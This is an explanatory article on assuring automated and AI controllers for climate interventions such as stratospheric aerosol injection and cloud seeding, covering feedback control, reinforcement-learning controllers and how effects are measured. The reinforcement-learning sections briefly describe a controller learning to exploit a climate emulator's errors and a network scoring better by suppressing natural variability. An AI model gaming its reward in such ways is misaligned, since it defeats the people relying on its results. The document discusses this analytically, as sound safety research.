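# Safety and assurance of AI systems that control climate interventions and critical infrastructure

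## What these systems are and where they exist today

Automated systems already control some critical infrastructure. Relays cut power to whole districts to save a grid from collapse, and computers can close a flood barrier ahead of a storm surge. Researchers have also studied algorithms that would decide how much reflective material to put into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, though so far only in climate models. Safety and assurance means finding out whether such systems will behave acceptably before people depend on them, and limiting the damage if they do not. The methods come mostly from control engineering and older safety-critical industries such as aviation, with some newer ones from machine learning research.

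An *order* is an instruction from the system that changes something physical, such as a ship's route or the mass of aerosol released this month. Forecasts and alarms are not orders. The *controller* is the algorithm that turns measurements into orders. It need not use AI: it may be a neural network trained on millions of examples or a three-line formula that an engineer wrote by hand. In *advisory operation* a person must approve each order, while in *closed-loop operation* orders take effect without approval. The same software can run either way, and the choice matters at least as much as how the controller works, because in advisory operation a person can reject a bad order if they have the time and information to notice it.

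*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification fits the real need. For example, the specification for a ship-routing controller might require every vessel to stay at least 50 km from the centre of a storm. Engineers could verify that the controller never breaks this rule, but the system would still be dangerous because some storms extend much farther than that. Validation is usually harder because there is no document to check the specification against.

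A *safe state* is a condition that people can leave a system in without causing serious harm. A lift stopped at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state. An airliner over the ocean cannot reach one until it lands, so switching off after a fault would not make it safe. This is why aircraft carry duplicate flight controls.

Two hypothetical orders show how different these problems can be. In the first, a controller that uses weather, traffic and security reports directs every ship bound for a narrow strait to take a longer route around it. In the second, a controller sets one month's aerosol injection, specifying how many tonnes of sulfur dioxide to release at 30° North and at 30° South. The aerosol order needs more explanation than the shipping order.

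### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposed way to cool the Earth by adding small reflective particles to the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and about 20 km up in the tropics. The most common proposal is for aircraft to release sulfur dioxide, a gas that turns into sulfate droplets over roughly a month. The Earth already reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight back to space, and the added particles would raise that share slightly, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

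Climate scientists measure such a push as *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times exerts a forcing of about +2.3 W/m². SAI would exert a negative forcing. It would not remove the carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to acidify, and the cooling would last only as long as somebody kept replenishing the particles.

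Volcanic eruptions provide the best real-world evidence. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put a large quantity of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface for a few years, by around 0.3°C at the peak. The Royal Society points out that the analogy is limited because an eruption is a single pulse, and the climate responds only partially before the particles are gone. The evidence for decades of continuous injection comes from climate models.

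The particles have a lifetime of about a year, which is the time a batch takes to decay to 37% of its starting amount. After three years, less than 5% remains. If injections are steady, the layer holds about 12 months' worth of material, so each monthly order supplies about a twelfth of it. Skipping one order thins the layer by about 8%, and doubling one by mistake thickens it by about the same amount. A single bad order is therefore a modest error, and the danger is a controller that repeats the same error every month.

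Wind spreads material released at one spot across its hemisphere within a few months, so no country can cool only itself this way. The material mostly stays in that hemisphere unless it was released near the equator. The choice of latitude also affects people far from the release. In models, injecting in only one hemisphere, or only near the equator, can cause large changes in tropical rainfall, so two programmes could produce the same global average temperature but quite different monsoons. This is a validation problem of the kind described above, because a controller could perfectly meet a specification written in terms of average temperature and still do serious harm.

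Nobody has reported an AI system directing SAI outside a computer simulation, and nobody is injecting aerosol on a scale that would alter the climate. However, *Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that more organisations have recently begun solar geoengineering operations or research, a category that includes SAI and schemes to alter clouds. It also cites a Center for International Environmental Law count of nearly 600 proposed outdoor geoengineering trials since 1971, more than half of them submitted between 2019 and 2023. Claims about an AI-run SAI programme must still rest on models, control theory and engineering judgement, whereas claims about infrastructure can draw on equipment that is running now.

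### Cloud seeding, the intervention that exists

Cloud seeding is the automated atmospheric intervention that people carry out today, and it is local and over within hours. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) describes the two main methods. In cold clouds, operators release silver iodide, which makes supercooled water (liquid below its normal freezing point) freeze and fall as snow. In warm clouds, they release salts, which help small droplets merge into drops heavy enough to reach the ground. Both methods require a suitable existing cloud.

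China has the largest cloud-seeding programme, on which it reportedly spent $2 billion between 2014 and 2021. Saudi Arabia reported spending over $256 million in 2022 on the first year of its programme. GAO reports both figures but did not verify them. Spending is much lower in the United States, where state and local agencies in nine states spent or planned to spend at least $20 million in 2024. The United Arab Emirates flew 110 seeding missions between January and the start of August 2026 (Ata, 2026, *The UAE has already carried out 110 cloud-seeding missions this year*).

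Machine learning is used mainly to choose which clouds to seed. *Drones, AI and nano-salt* (Vasundharadevi, 2026) reports that the Emirati weather service has a tool that uses satellite and radar data to spot seedable clouds and forecast rain up to six hours ahead. Four crewed King Air aircraft do the seeding, and the service also owns one research drone that can seed. According to the same article, the Emirati research programme is inviting proposals on coordinated fleets of autonomous drones, among other topics, with $3 million in total funding across all topics. This suggests that such fleets are not yet in routine use.

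Drones have gone further in the United States. At the end of 2024 GAO still classed them among technologies "in development or used infrequently". Since then Rainmaker, a Californian company founded in 2023, has built its business on them. In slides about an Idaho watershed, Rainmaker (2026) lists state agencies in Idaho, Utah and Colorado as operational partners. Atmo, which makes AI weather forecasts, has announced an alliance in which its deep-learning models identify good seeding conditions and Rainmaker's drones "can act on those insights immediately". Rainmaker describes the drone as "ground-controlled" and its software as a command centre for forecasting, site selection and planning, so this looks much more like advisory operation, with people involved between the forecast and the seeding, than the closed-loop operation Atmo's wording suggests. That description does not specify how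 much of a flight plan the software writes or how often anyone changes it.

American operators must report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but even accurate, complete reports would not show whether a person or a program picked the cloud. The required items that GAO describes in its 2026 audit are details such as dates, locations and quantities of material. GAO also estimated that 78% of the initial reports on file contain at least one error and 32% lack the required map.

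#### Does it work?

Cloud seeding increases precipitation from cold clouds over mountains, but by an uncertain amount. In a 2017 field experiment in Idaho called SNOWIE, researchers used radar to follow the whole process, from silver iodide to ice crystals to snow on the ground. One 24-minute run of seeding produced about 340,000 cubic metres of water, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization reports that estimates of the extra precipitation range from 0 to 20% across studies, and it cannot explain the spread. Idaho Power, a utility that seeds every winter to fill its hydroelectric reservoirs, estimates its own average gain at about 10%.

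The World Meteorological Organization gives no range for warm clouds because too much about the process remains uncertain. The Emirati programme seeds mostly convective clouds with salt, so Vasundharadevi's figure for it, a gain of up to 15%, deserves less confidence than the Idaho figure.

The evidence for drones in particular is thin. In July 2023 a Chinese team flew two drones over grassland in Xinjiang, releasing about a kilogram of silver iodide in four flights. heise online's *Weather test* reports 3.8% more precipitation over 8,000 square kilometres in a day, and The Watchers (2025) puts the extra water at over 70,000 cubic metres. Spread over that area, 70,000 cubic metres is less than a hundredth of a millimetre of rain, while ordinary rain gauges measure in steps of a tenth of a millimetre or more. The result must therefore depend almost entirely on a calculation of how much rain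 would have fallen anyway, and one test on one day is a weak check on that calculation.

Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) describes seven seeding missions that two drones flew over about three hours on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula in August 2026, burning 19 flares containing about 374 grams of silver iodide. The company found seven matching signatures on a government weather radar and estimated that seeding added 45 to 65 acre-feet of precipitation, or roughly 56,000 to 80,000 cubic metres. The separate signatures are decent evidence that seeding had some effect. The volume is less certain because natural precipitation was falling at the time, the supercooled water that seeding depends on appeared only intermittently, and the estimate is the operator's own. Rainmaker says its method resembles one that Katja Friedrich, an atmospheric scientist who worked on SNOWIE, published with colleagues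 in 2020. Friedrich told National Geographic that drone seeding shows promise, but she was sceptical of the company's numbers and worried that "cloud seeding is being oversold because we have a water crisis."

Cloud seeding has been practiced for some eighty years, its effects appear in minutes to hours, and radar can observe the cloud, yet specialists still argue about how much a seeding order achieved. The effects of the aerosol order would be harder to assess in nearly every respect.

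### What makes one order harder to assure than another

Four properties decide most of the difficulty.

| Property | Diverting ships from a strait | One month's aerosol injection |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Minutes to hours | Months for the aerosol to form and spread; years to decades for temperature |
| Reversibility | Mostly: ships can turn back, but lost time and collisions stay | Nobody can recall the particles; most of a batch is gone after a year |
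| Chances to learn | Many, with results in plain view | Twelve a year, with overlapping effects on one planet |
| Safe state | Usually: wait in open water | Stopping, while the cooling is small; no simple one later |

A diversion takes effect so quickly that a person may have little time to block a bad one, but the mistake is obvious the same day. With aerosol, people have weeks to argue over an order before anyone flies it, but its effect on temperature is slow to appear and hard to detect. In climate models, about half of the temperature response to a sustained change in forcing occurs within ten years and only two-thirds within a century, and the Royal Society warns that confident detection of an effect on surface temperature might take decades. A controller could be wrong for years before temperature measurements revealed it, although instruments that observe the particles themselves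 would give some indication sooner.

After *n* independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten years of monthly injection gives 120 orders, so even a decade without failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.5% per order. The evidence would be weaker still because the orders are not independent, since each adds to a layer that the previous dozen built, and because there is no second Earth without SAI for comparison. A controller that routes a hundred ships a day passes 120 trials on its second day, but these are ordinary course changes. They provide less evidence than their number suggests about how it would handle a rare event such as clearing a whole strait of ships.

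Ships can generally reach a safe state by slowing down or waiting at sea, if there is room and the weather allows, and each has a master aboard who can steer without the controller. An SAI programme could simply stop in its first years. It loses this option as the aerosol comes to mask a large amount of warming, because an abrupt halt would then let the climate return to roughly its unmasked state within a decade or two. This rapid warming is known as termination shock. Repeating last month's order would keep conditions steady for a while, but only if that order was right.

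## How a controller decides how much aerosol to inject

If an aerosol programme used a climate model to set every future year's injection in advance, the schedule would go wrong, because nobody knows exactly how much forcing a tonne of sulfur dioxide produces or how strongly the climate responds to it. Cavraro points out in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) that plans computed in advance are very sensitive to errors in the model behind them. The usual remedy is *feedback control*, which means adjusting each injection order according to the gap between the measured state and the target. If the world turns out warmer than intended, the next order is larger.

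A real programme would probably end up using feedback even if nobody designed it to. The particles need constant replenishment, so somebody has to keep choosing how much to inject, and recent temperatures are bound to influence the choice. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2014) made this argument in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control* and worked out how such a feedback loop would affect the climate. Their analysis applies whether a committee or a computer makes the decisions, because it depends only on the rule for adjusting the amount and how long each adjustment takes.

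### Controlling one temperature

The analysis starts from a deliberately crude climate. A *box-diffusion model* treats the Earth's surface as a thin layer that warms and cools quickly, on top of a deep ocean into which heat slowly spreads:

C · dT/dt = F − λT − (heat flowing into the deep ocean)

Here T is the change in global average surface temperature, dT/dt is how fast it is changing, F is the radiative forcing, C is the heat capacity of the surface layer, and λ is how much extra heat the Earth sheds to space for each degree of warming. MacMartin and colleagues fitted these values to HadCM3L, a full three-dimensional climate model. With their λ of 1.2 W/m² per degree, a doubling of carbon dioxide (about 3.7 W/m²) eventually warms the surface by about 3.1°C. The deep ocean makes this response slow.

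The controller is a single line:

Fc = kp·Te + ki·∫Te dt

Te is the temperature error, the measured temperature minus the target. Fc is the amount of cooling the controller calls for, which this study represents as a percentage cut in sunlight instead of an amount of aerosol. The integral, ∫Te dt, is the running total of all errors since the programme began, in degree-years. The two *gains*, kp and ki, are fixed numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error and to the running total, respectively. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control and use it in many ordinary machines.

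Suppose the world has been 0.2°C too warm for three years, a running total of 0.6 degree-years. With the lower of the study's two pairs of gains (kp = 0.6 and ki = 0.9), the proportional term contributes a 0.12% cut in sunlight and the integral term contributes 0.54%. For comparison, a 2.3% cut would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide in HadCM3L.

A proportional controller adds cooling only while an error exists, so by itself it would settle somewhat above the target temperature. The integral term corrects this by responding to the running total of the error, which remains when the error reaches zero and keeps the cooling in place. It also compensates for bad assumptions. If the aerosol works half as well as expected, the error persists and the total grows until the cooling is sufficient. MacMartin and colleagues found that a factor-of-two mistake of this kind changes how quickly the temperature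 reaches the target but not where it settles, as long as the gains are not so high that the loop becomes unstable.

### Why steadying the climate also disturbs it

Temperature also rises and falls naturally from year to year, and the PI formula treats a natural warm spell exactly like greenhouse warming. The *sensitivity function* describes the consequences:

S = 1/(1 + GK)

G describes how much the temperature moves, and how late, when the forcing oscillates at a given frequency. K describes how much cooling the controller sets, and how late, when the temperature oscillates at the same frequency. Both are complex numbers, which represent size and timing together. The magnitude of S is the size of a temperature swing with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A magnitude of 0.3 means feedback makes the swing 70% smaller, and a magnitude of 1.6 means feedback makes it 60% larger.

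For slow changes such as greenhouse warming, GK is large and S is small, which is the purpose of the controller. For very fast changes GK is close to zero, S is close to 1, and the feedback makes little difference. Trouble arises in between, where GK can come close to −1. The denominator then shrinks and S rises above 1. Better gains can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because of a theorem in control theory:

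∫ log|S| dω = 0

The integral runs over all frequencies ω. The logarithm is negative where feedback damps swings and positive where it amplifies them, so damping at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. A controller that damps slow temperature errors must therefore amplify some of the faster natural variability.

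This happens because corrections arrive late. MacMartin and colleagues compare the problem to an unfamiliar shower, where an impatient person keeps turning up the heat because the water is still cold and then gets scalded. Slow decisions make this worse. If officials adjust the injection every two years using the average temperature of the previous two, their information is on average a year old when they act. Each decision then stays in force for two years, so at a typical moment it is another year old, which brings the total delay to about two years.

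A delay of N years shifts the controller's response to a cycle of angular frequency ω by ωN radians. For a natural cycle that repeats every six years, ω is 2π/6 per year, so a two-year delay shifts the response by 2π/3 radians, or 120 degrees. Cooling in response to a warm peak therefore takes effect a third of a cycle later, when the temperature is already below average and still falling. By the model's formula, the ocean's inertia adds roughly another 37 degrees at this frequency, and the integral term adds further lag, bringing the total shift close to 180 degrees. The controller then cools the world at the coldest part of the cycle and lets it warm at the warmest. The same two-year delay shifts the response to a sixty-year cycle by only 12 degrees, so feedback can still handle slow warming.

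This limits how fast a controller can safely respond. MacMartin and colleagues measured the response time as the time to close about 63% of the gap to the target. To keep the amplification below 20% at every frequency, the response time must be at least 3.4 years if the controller makes decisions every year and 6.3 years if it makes them every two years. To keep it below 10%, the minimums are 6.7 and 11 years, respectively. Their faster controller, with gains twice as high as in the example above, amplified some natural swings by 60% even with yearly decisions.

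The global average temperature naturally varies by only about 0.1 degrees from year to year, so amplifying these swings by 20% adds about 0.02 degrees. The swings are larger over land, though, and nobody knows how ecosystems would react to a change in the rhythm of the swings.

The researchers then tried the same controllers in HadCM3L, starting in 2040 with the 2020 temperature as the target. All of them reached the target, but with high gains and decisions every two years the temperature kept oscillating around it, as the simple model had predicted. The researchers extended the simulations to 2500, and the amplification at each frequency closely matched the predictions. This is good evidence that the theory holds in a more complicated climate model, but weaker evidence that it holds in the real climate, because the simple model's values came from HadCM3L. The simulations also dimmed the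 Sun directly, whereas real aerosol takes months to form and spread, which would add to the delay.

The analysis shows that making small adjustments often is better than waiting to average over more years, even for an official worried about overreacting to noise. The integral term already averages the past, so further averaging only adds delay. MacMartin and colleagues worry that frequent adjustment conflicts with the slow procedures that legitimate political decisions may require. The conflict depends on how slow the procedure is. Reviewing each order for two weeks would shift a six-year cycle by about 2 degrees of phase, so advisory operation barely reduces stability. A treaty body that revised the injection every second year would reduce stability a great deal.

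### Three temperatures and four latitudes

*First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that controls three temperature measures together, because the global average is a poor guide to regional rainfall. T0 is the global average. T1 weights each latitude by its sine, so it rises when the Northern Hemisphere warms more than the Southern. T2 gives negative weight to the tropics and positive weight to latitudes nearer the poles, so it rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. Carbon dioxide raises all three. Earlier simulations that injected aerosol in the tropics lowered T0 but left the poles too warm and upset the balance between the hemispheres.

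Once every simulated year, the algorithm sets how much sulfur dioxide to inject at 30° South, 15° South, 15° North and 30° North, about 5 km above the bottom of the stratosphere. It starts from an advance estimate, called *feedforward*. In the study's high-emissions scenario, the world warms by 0.0595°C a year. Earlier runs suggested that one unit of optical depth, a measure of how much light the aerosol layer blocks, cools the world by 5.26°C. To offset the warming, optical depth therefore has to grow by about 0.011 a year (0.0595 ÷ 5.26).

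PI feedback then corrects the estimate, using gains that give a response time of about five years. For T0 both gains are 0.028. If the first year ends 0.2°C too warm, each term adds 0.0056 to the optical depth, or 0.0112 in total. This is about as large as a year's planned increase, and in the simulated climate it takes roughly 0.9 million extra tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Similar formulas handle T1 and T2, with extra terms because aerosol meant to cool the whole planet also changes them. The algorithm then converts the desired pattern of aerosol into tonnes to inject at each latitude, scaling the pattern back where the calculated injection would otherwise be negative.

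Over eighty simulated years, the typical errors in T0, T1 and T2 were 0.19, 0.06 and 0.04°C, in a scenario where the world would otherwise have warmed by well over 4°C. By the final year, the injections had reached 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide and the global optical depth was 0.52. In a similar model, optical depth peaked at about 0.2 after the Pinatubo eruption, so the injections would have kept the stratosphere far hazier than the eruption did.

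The most convincing result of the experiment is that the controller met its targets despite a mistake in the plan, without anyone stepping in to correct it. The feedforward estimate came from simulations lasting only ten years, too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so the researchers overestimated how much aerosol the Southern Hemisphere would need. They had expected steadily growing injections at 15° South, but with feedback the controller ended up injecting very little there. They later calculated that the planned yearly increase in optical depth should have been 0.0079 instead of 0.011.

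The controller did less well on outcomes it had no targets for. Aerosol cools high latitudes only when the Sun is up, so meeting a target for the yearly average made summers there too cool and left winters too warm. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level. Kravitz and colleagues tested the algorithm only in the model they had used to design it, although they list a trial in an independent model as one of four necessary steps. Few other models at the time could simulate the aerosol well enough.

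Other groups have since used the algorithm widely. *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (Xia, Robock and Tilmes, 2026) draws on an ensemble of twenty simulations in which the algorithm met its temperature targets, with injections of 53 million tonnes a year by 2100. The algorithm has also worked in a British model, UKESM1, but it distributed the injections quite differently there. In one standard experiment, it placed most of the injection at 30° North and South in UKESM1 but at 15° South in CESM2, an American model. This disagreement is a reason not to copy an injection schedule from any single model.

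A more serious problem is that a controller can meet all three temperature targets while the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water northwards, continues to weaken. *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz, 2026) reports two 150-year CESM2 simulations with the same steadily rising carbon dioxide and the same targets. Both met the targets, but the circulation continued to weaken in the run that injected mostly at 15° South and stopped weakening in the run that injected mostly at 30° North and South. A controller that uses only T0, T1 and T2 cannot distinguish these outcomes, and simulations of 35 or 50 years, which are common in this field, may be too short to show the difference.

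#### The same method for marine clouds

Feedback control also works in simulations of *marine cloud brightening*, a proposal to make low clouds over the ocean more reflective by spraying fine sea salt particles into them. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the first such controller and published the final results in *First Simulations of Feedback Algorithm-Regulated Marine Cloud Brightening* (2025). Each year, the controller adjusts the area of ocean to treat. In a moderate-emissions scenario in the climate model CESM2, it held global warming at 1.5°C about as well as a comparable aerosol controller, but took longer to converge than its designers intended.

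Engineers could change the clouds much faster than a stratospheric layer, which would remove part of the delay, but the ocean would still respond slowly. Brightening clouds over only some parts of the ocean also cools the world very unevenly. Controlling the global average did not fix the regional side effects, and a controller with one target and one adjustable quantity could hardly have done so.

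### Controllers that learn by trial and error

All the controllers so far are linear, so doubling the error doubles the correction. Before choosing the gains, an engineer has to run dedicated simulations to measure how each injection affects each target. *Reinforcement learning* replaces much of this work by training a controller through trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It could in principle find strategies that no linear formula can express.

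Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed this for aerosol injection. Their controller would choose an amount for each of 73 latitude bands once a year, over episodes of ten years. With ten possible levels per band there are 10⁷³ possible orders each year, so trying them all is out of the question. The reward for each year is

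−max [αP·|ΔP| + αT·|ΔT|]

where ΔP and ΔT are the changes in precipitation and temperature at a given place relative to pre-industrial conditions, and αP and αT set how much each counts. The maximum runs over every place on the map, so the score depends entirely on whichever place has changed the most. This is an attempt to stop the controller from sacrificing one region to improve the average.

This version of an attractive idea would be hard to learn from. In any one year, the worst of the map's 7,000 or so grid cells will often be one that just had unusual weather, in which case better orders would barely affect the score. The proposal also assumes that all the aerosol disappears within a year, but more than a third of a batch remains after twelve months.

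The other obstacle was that HadCM3, the climate model Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold chose, was slow. One simulated year took about 15 hours on a single processor, so a ten-year episode would take about six days. They proposed training the controller on an *emulator*, a fast neural network that approximates HadCM3, and then checking the result in HadCM3, because a controller can learn to exploit an emulator's errors. Their paper sets out this plan but does not report a trained controller.

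#### A trained controller

Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller with reinforcement learning. They did not need an emulator because they used an older climate model that takes less computing power, the Community Atmosphere Model 3.0, on a coarse grid. Its "slab" ocean is a single layer with no currents or deep water. They first tested the learning algorithm on a one-dimensional energy-balance model, for which they could calculate the best answer by hand, and the algorithm found that answer.

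In the larger model the controller is a neural network. Each month it receives maps of how far temperature and precipitation minus evaporation (P−E, a measure of how wet a place is) have departed from present-day conditions. It then sets the aerosol concentration in seven latitude bins. The researchers calculated the reward as follows:

1. For each latitude, they took the size of the temperature departure, ignoring its sign, and averaged it over the globe. They did the same for P−E.
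2. They divided each average by its value in a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide and no aerosol, so that the two could be compared.
3. They squared the two ratios, added them, took the square root and put a minus sign in front.

A perfect month scores zero, and a month as bad as one with doubled carbon dioxide and no aerosol scores about −1.4. The total reward for an episode is the sum of its 360 monthly scores.

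The controller had three tasks, each beginning with a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. In the first, injection started at once and the aim was to keep the present climate. In the second, injection started about five years later, after the world had warmed by a further 1.5°C, and the aim was to undo that warming. In the third, injection also started late, but only temperature in the tropics counted.

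On the first task, the untrained network scored −400. After 34 training episodes of 30 simulated years each, or about 12,000 monthly decisions, it scored −99 and stopped improving. The best constant, uniform aerosol layer the researchers could find scored −124. The trained strategy's total amount of aerosol hardly changed over time, so most of its advantage over the constant layer must have come from how it spread the aerosol across latitudes. It put more in the inner tropics and near the poles, as theory suggests it should.

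In the late-start tasks, where the aim was to reverse warming that had already happened, the network instead began with about 50% more aerosol than it needed in the long run and tapered off over ten years. The extra cooling counteracts the heat already stored in the ocean. Quan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a very simple energy-balance model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the network. They also warn that people running a programme that begins in an emergency have an incentive to inject a lot immediately, before anyone has had time to test it.

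#### Why the reward used five-year averages

Quan and colleagues calculated the reward from five-year running averages so that the network would gain little from suppressing natural variability, which was not part of its task. Even an undisturbed climate departs from its own average every month, and each departure lowers the reward, so a network scored on monthly values might learn to cancel these departures. Averaging over five years smooths out most of the short swings. The researchers saw no large change in variability, although on the first task the trained controller scored slightly better than an undisturbed climate, which means that it suppressed natural variability a little.

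This solution has a drawback that the 2014 analysis helps to explain. The network's inputs are also five-year averages, so its information is on average two and a half years old. For a twelve-year natural cycle, that is a phase lag of 75 degrees, and the ocean adds further lag. MacMartin and colleagues expect the waterbed trade-off to constrain more elaborate controllers as well as PI control. A 30-year episode contains only two and a half twelve-year cycles, too few to measure whether the network amplifies them.

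#### What one repeated scenario leaves untested

Every training episode and the final evaluation began from the same initial conditions and followed the same doubling of carbon dioxide. The runs differed only because of random variation in the network's choices and in the weather that followed. The −99 is therefore weak evidence of how the controller would cope with gradually rising emissions, a large volcanic eruption, a month of missed flights or a climate more sensitive than the simulated one.

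The network's high score on the first task does not show that it uses feedback well. A good fixed pattern of aerosol might have scored nearly as highly, since the total amount hardly varied. One test would be to halve the aerosol's effectiveness after training and see whether the network compensates, as a PI controller would.

Researchers in other fields train controllers on far more varied simulations. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion. The controller was trained on 4,000 simulated episodes under uncertain conditions. Climate models are too slow for this much training. Quan and colleagues estimate that about 30 episodes of 100 years each in a state-of-the-art model would take two months on 2,000 processors. At that rate, 4,000 episodes would take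 about 22 years.

Their controller also sets the aerosol concentration directly, at an altitude of about 40 km, and the simulated winds do not move the aerosol. A real controller can only inject gas, which then takes time to form particles and spread. Quan and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and it shows that a network can learn a sensible strategy from a few dozen simulations.

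#### Learning from gradients

Trial and error is wasteful because each simulation yields only a score. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) used a climate model that can also calculate how a small change in each control decision would have changed the result. They warmed the ocean surface by 4°C and had an optimiser choose how much to cool it in each of five latitude bands, revising the choice every eight days. The chosen cooling removed 92.3% of the resulting warming over land. The strategy also worked in two other models without further training, a better check than Quan and colleagues could make.

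The optimiser concentrated the cooling at the equator and dried out the tropics when its only target was the average land temperature. Changing the target to the pattern of land temperature reduced the error in equatorial rainfall almost tenfold, even though the target did not include rainfall.

However, the experiment leaves out the hardest part of a controller's job, which is dealing with delay. It prescribes the sea surface temperature, so there is no slow ocean response, and there is no aerosol whose effect takes time to appear. The gradients also become useless beyond about four weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic, whereas real cooling takes years. Holding the cooling in each of the five bands constant at its average worked just as well as varying it, so the optimiser had in effect found five numbers, one for each band.

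### Linear or learned control

Nobody has yet compared a learned controller with the algorithm of Kravitz and colleagues in the same climate model. Quan and colleagues compared theirs with a constant layer, which they describe as only a simple reference. Dubey and colleagues compared their strategy with a baseline that assumes a linear climate response. Their strategy did better on every variable while using somewhat more cooling, but the baseline used fixed amounts and had no feedback, unlike the algorithm of Kravitz and colleagues.

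Linear control has a clear advantage on stability because an engineer can calculate the controller's sensitivity function before switching it on and see how much error in the climate model it will tolerate. The calculation depends on the accuracy of that model, but it shows which frequencies are dangerous and how close the system is to instability. There is no comparable calculation for a trained neural network, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that stability is not guaranteed. Designers could make stability part of the training. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning controller whose reward depends on behaviour at each frequency, and reports better performance without a loss of robustness. An aerosol controller could likewise be penalised for amplifying six-year cycles, although it would need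 very long simulations to learn to avoid this.

Learned control looks better when there are many goals. According to Quan and colleagues, no linear algorithm in this field has controlled more than three climate objectives at once, and each new one requires more manual work. A reward function can include every location on the map. This advantage is limited, because no controller can use seven latitude bins to control the temperature and rainfall of thousands of places independently. Adding goals mostly adds compromises, and the weights in the reward determine how those are resolved. Quan and colleagues gave temperature and precipitation minus evaporation (P−E) equal weight after scaling. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in a real programme the choice of weights would be a decision about whose climate matters, and engineers should not make it.

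Linear control is also much easier to understand. Anyone with the temperature record and a calculator can check an injection amount set by the Kravitz algorithm and work out how much of it came from the advance estimate, last year's error and the errors of earlier years. People can study a neural network's strategy after the fact, as Quan and colleagues did with their energy-balance model, but that explains the general pattern, not why this month's injection amount is 10% larger than last month's.

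Combining the two approaches currently seems the most sensible use of learning. Researchers could use a learned optimiser in advance to search for good latitudes and a good initial schedule, record the result in a short table, and leave the yearly corrections to a PI controller. This would capture much of what the learned strategies have achieved so far, since the best of them were nearly constant in time. It would also keep the part that reacts to measurements simple enough to analyse.

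## How the system measures the effect of its orders

A feedback controller reacts to a temperature error whatever its cause, but the people responsible for the controller need to know the cause. If the world is 0.1°C too warm, they have to find out whether the aircraft delivered less than the controller ordered, the particles reflected less sunlight than expected, or the year was naturally warm. An order affects the injection first, then the particle layer, then radiative forcing, and finally regional climate. Measuring the injection takes hours or days, but measuring the effect on regional climate can take more than a decade because natural variability is large compared with the effect.

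### Injection and the particle layer

A programme's own flight records would be the quickest measurement, and satellites could check them independently. Smith and colleagues argue in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (2026) that instruments already in orbit could see the sulfur dioxide plumes of any programme large enough to affect another country's climate, long before the programme had that effect. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues simulated a proposed infrared satellite in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* (2026). It would detect a plume within hours to a few days and estimate its mass, even for releases of a few tonnes to some tens of tonnes. They conclude that existing satellites cannot do this and expect no suitable instrument in the near future.

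The gas then has to turn into particles and spread. In *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025) tested whether a satellite could detect the resulting layer. They simulated continuous injection at the equator and calculated how much sunlight would reach an instrument that watches the Sun rise and set through the atmosphere. They then worked backwards from the sunlight to the particles, allowing for errors in temperature, pressure, ozone and the direction in which the instrument points. With 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide injected a year, the layer was not detectable in the first month, but it was detectable once it had become steady after about two years.

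At the injection altitude, the estimated error was about 3% at the best latitudes and reached 47% near the South Pole in July. Skipping one monthly order thins a steady layer by about 8%, so this kind of instrument might reveal a missed order. Lange and colleagues did not test this, and natural changes in the layer would make a missed order harder to detect.

Nobody yet knows how precise or frequent measurements must be to adjust injections with confidence, according to *Observational requirements for the stratosphere* by Reflective, an organisation that works on SAI research. *The Imminent Data Desert* warns that two satellite platforms are near the end of their lives and that losing them will leave a substantial gap in stratospheric measurements. Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure* recommends at least a few years of baseline monitoring before any deployment and estimates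 that one replacement instrument could be working 3.5 years after it receives funding. A programme that began during the gap would lack a good record of the undisturbed stratosphere for comparison.

### Radiative forcing

Satellites also measure albedo, the share of incoming sunlight that the Earth reflects (about 0.29), which is the most direct check on forcing. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering* (2014), Seidel, Feingold and colleagues added artificial increases to the satellite record for 2000–2012 and ran a standard statistical test to see which ones it would detect. With five years of earlier data and one year of new data, the smallest sudden rise in global albedo that the test detected 95% of the time was 0.002, or about 0.7 W/m². Gradual rises were harder to detect. Natural variation from month to month was about 2.5 times the measurement uncertainty,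 so a better instrument alone would not help much.

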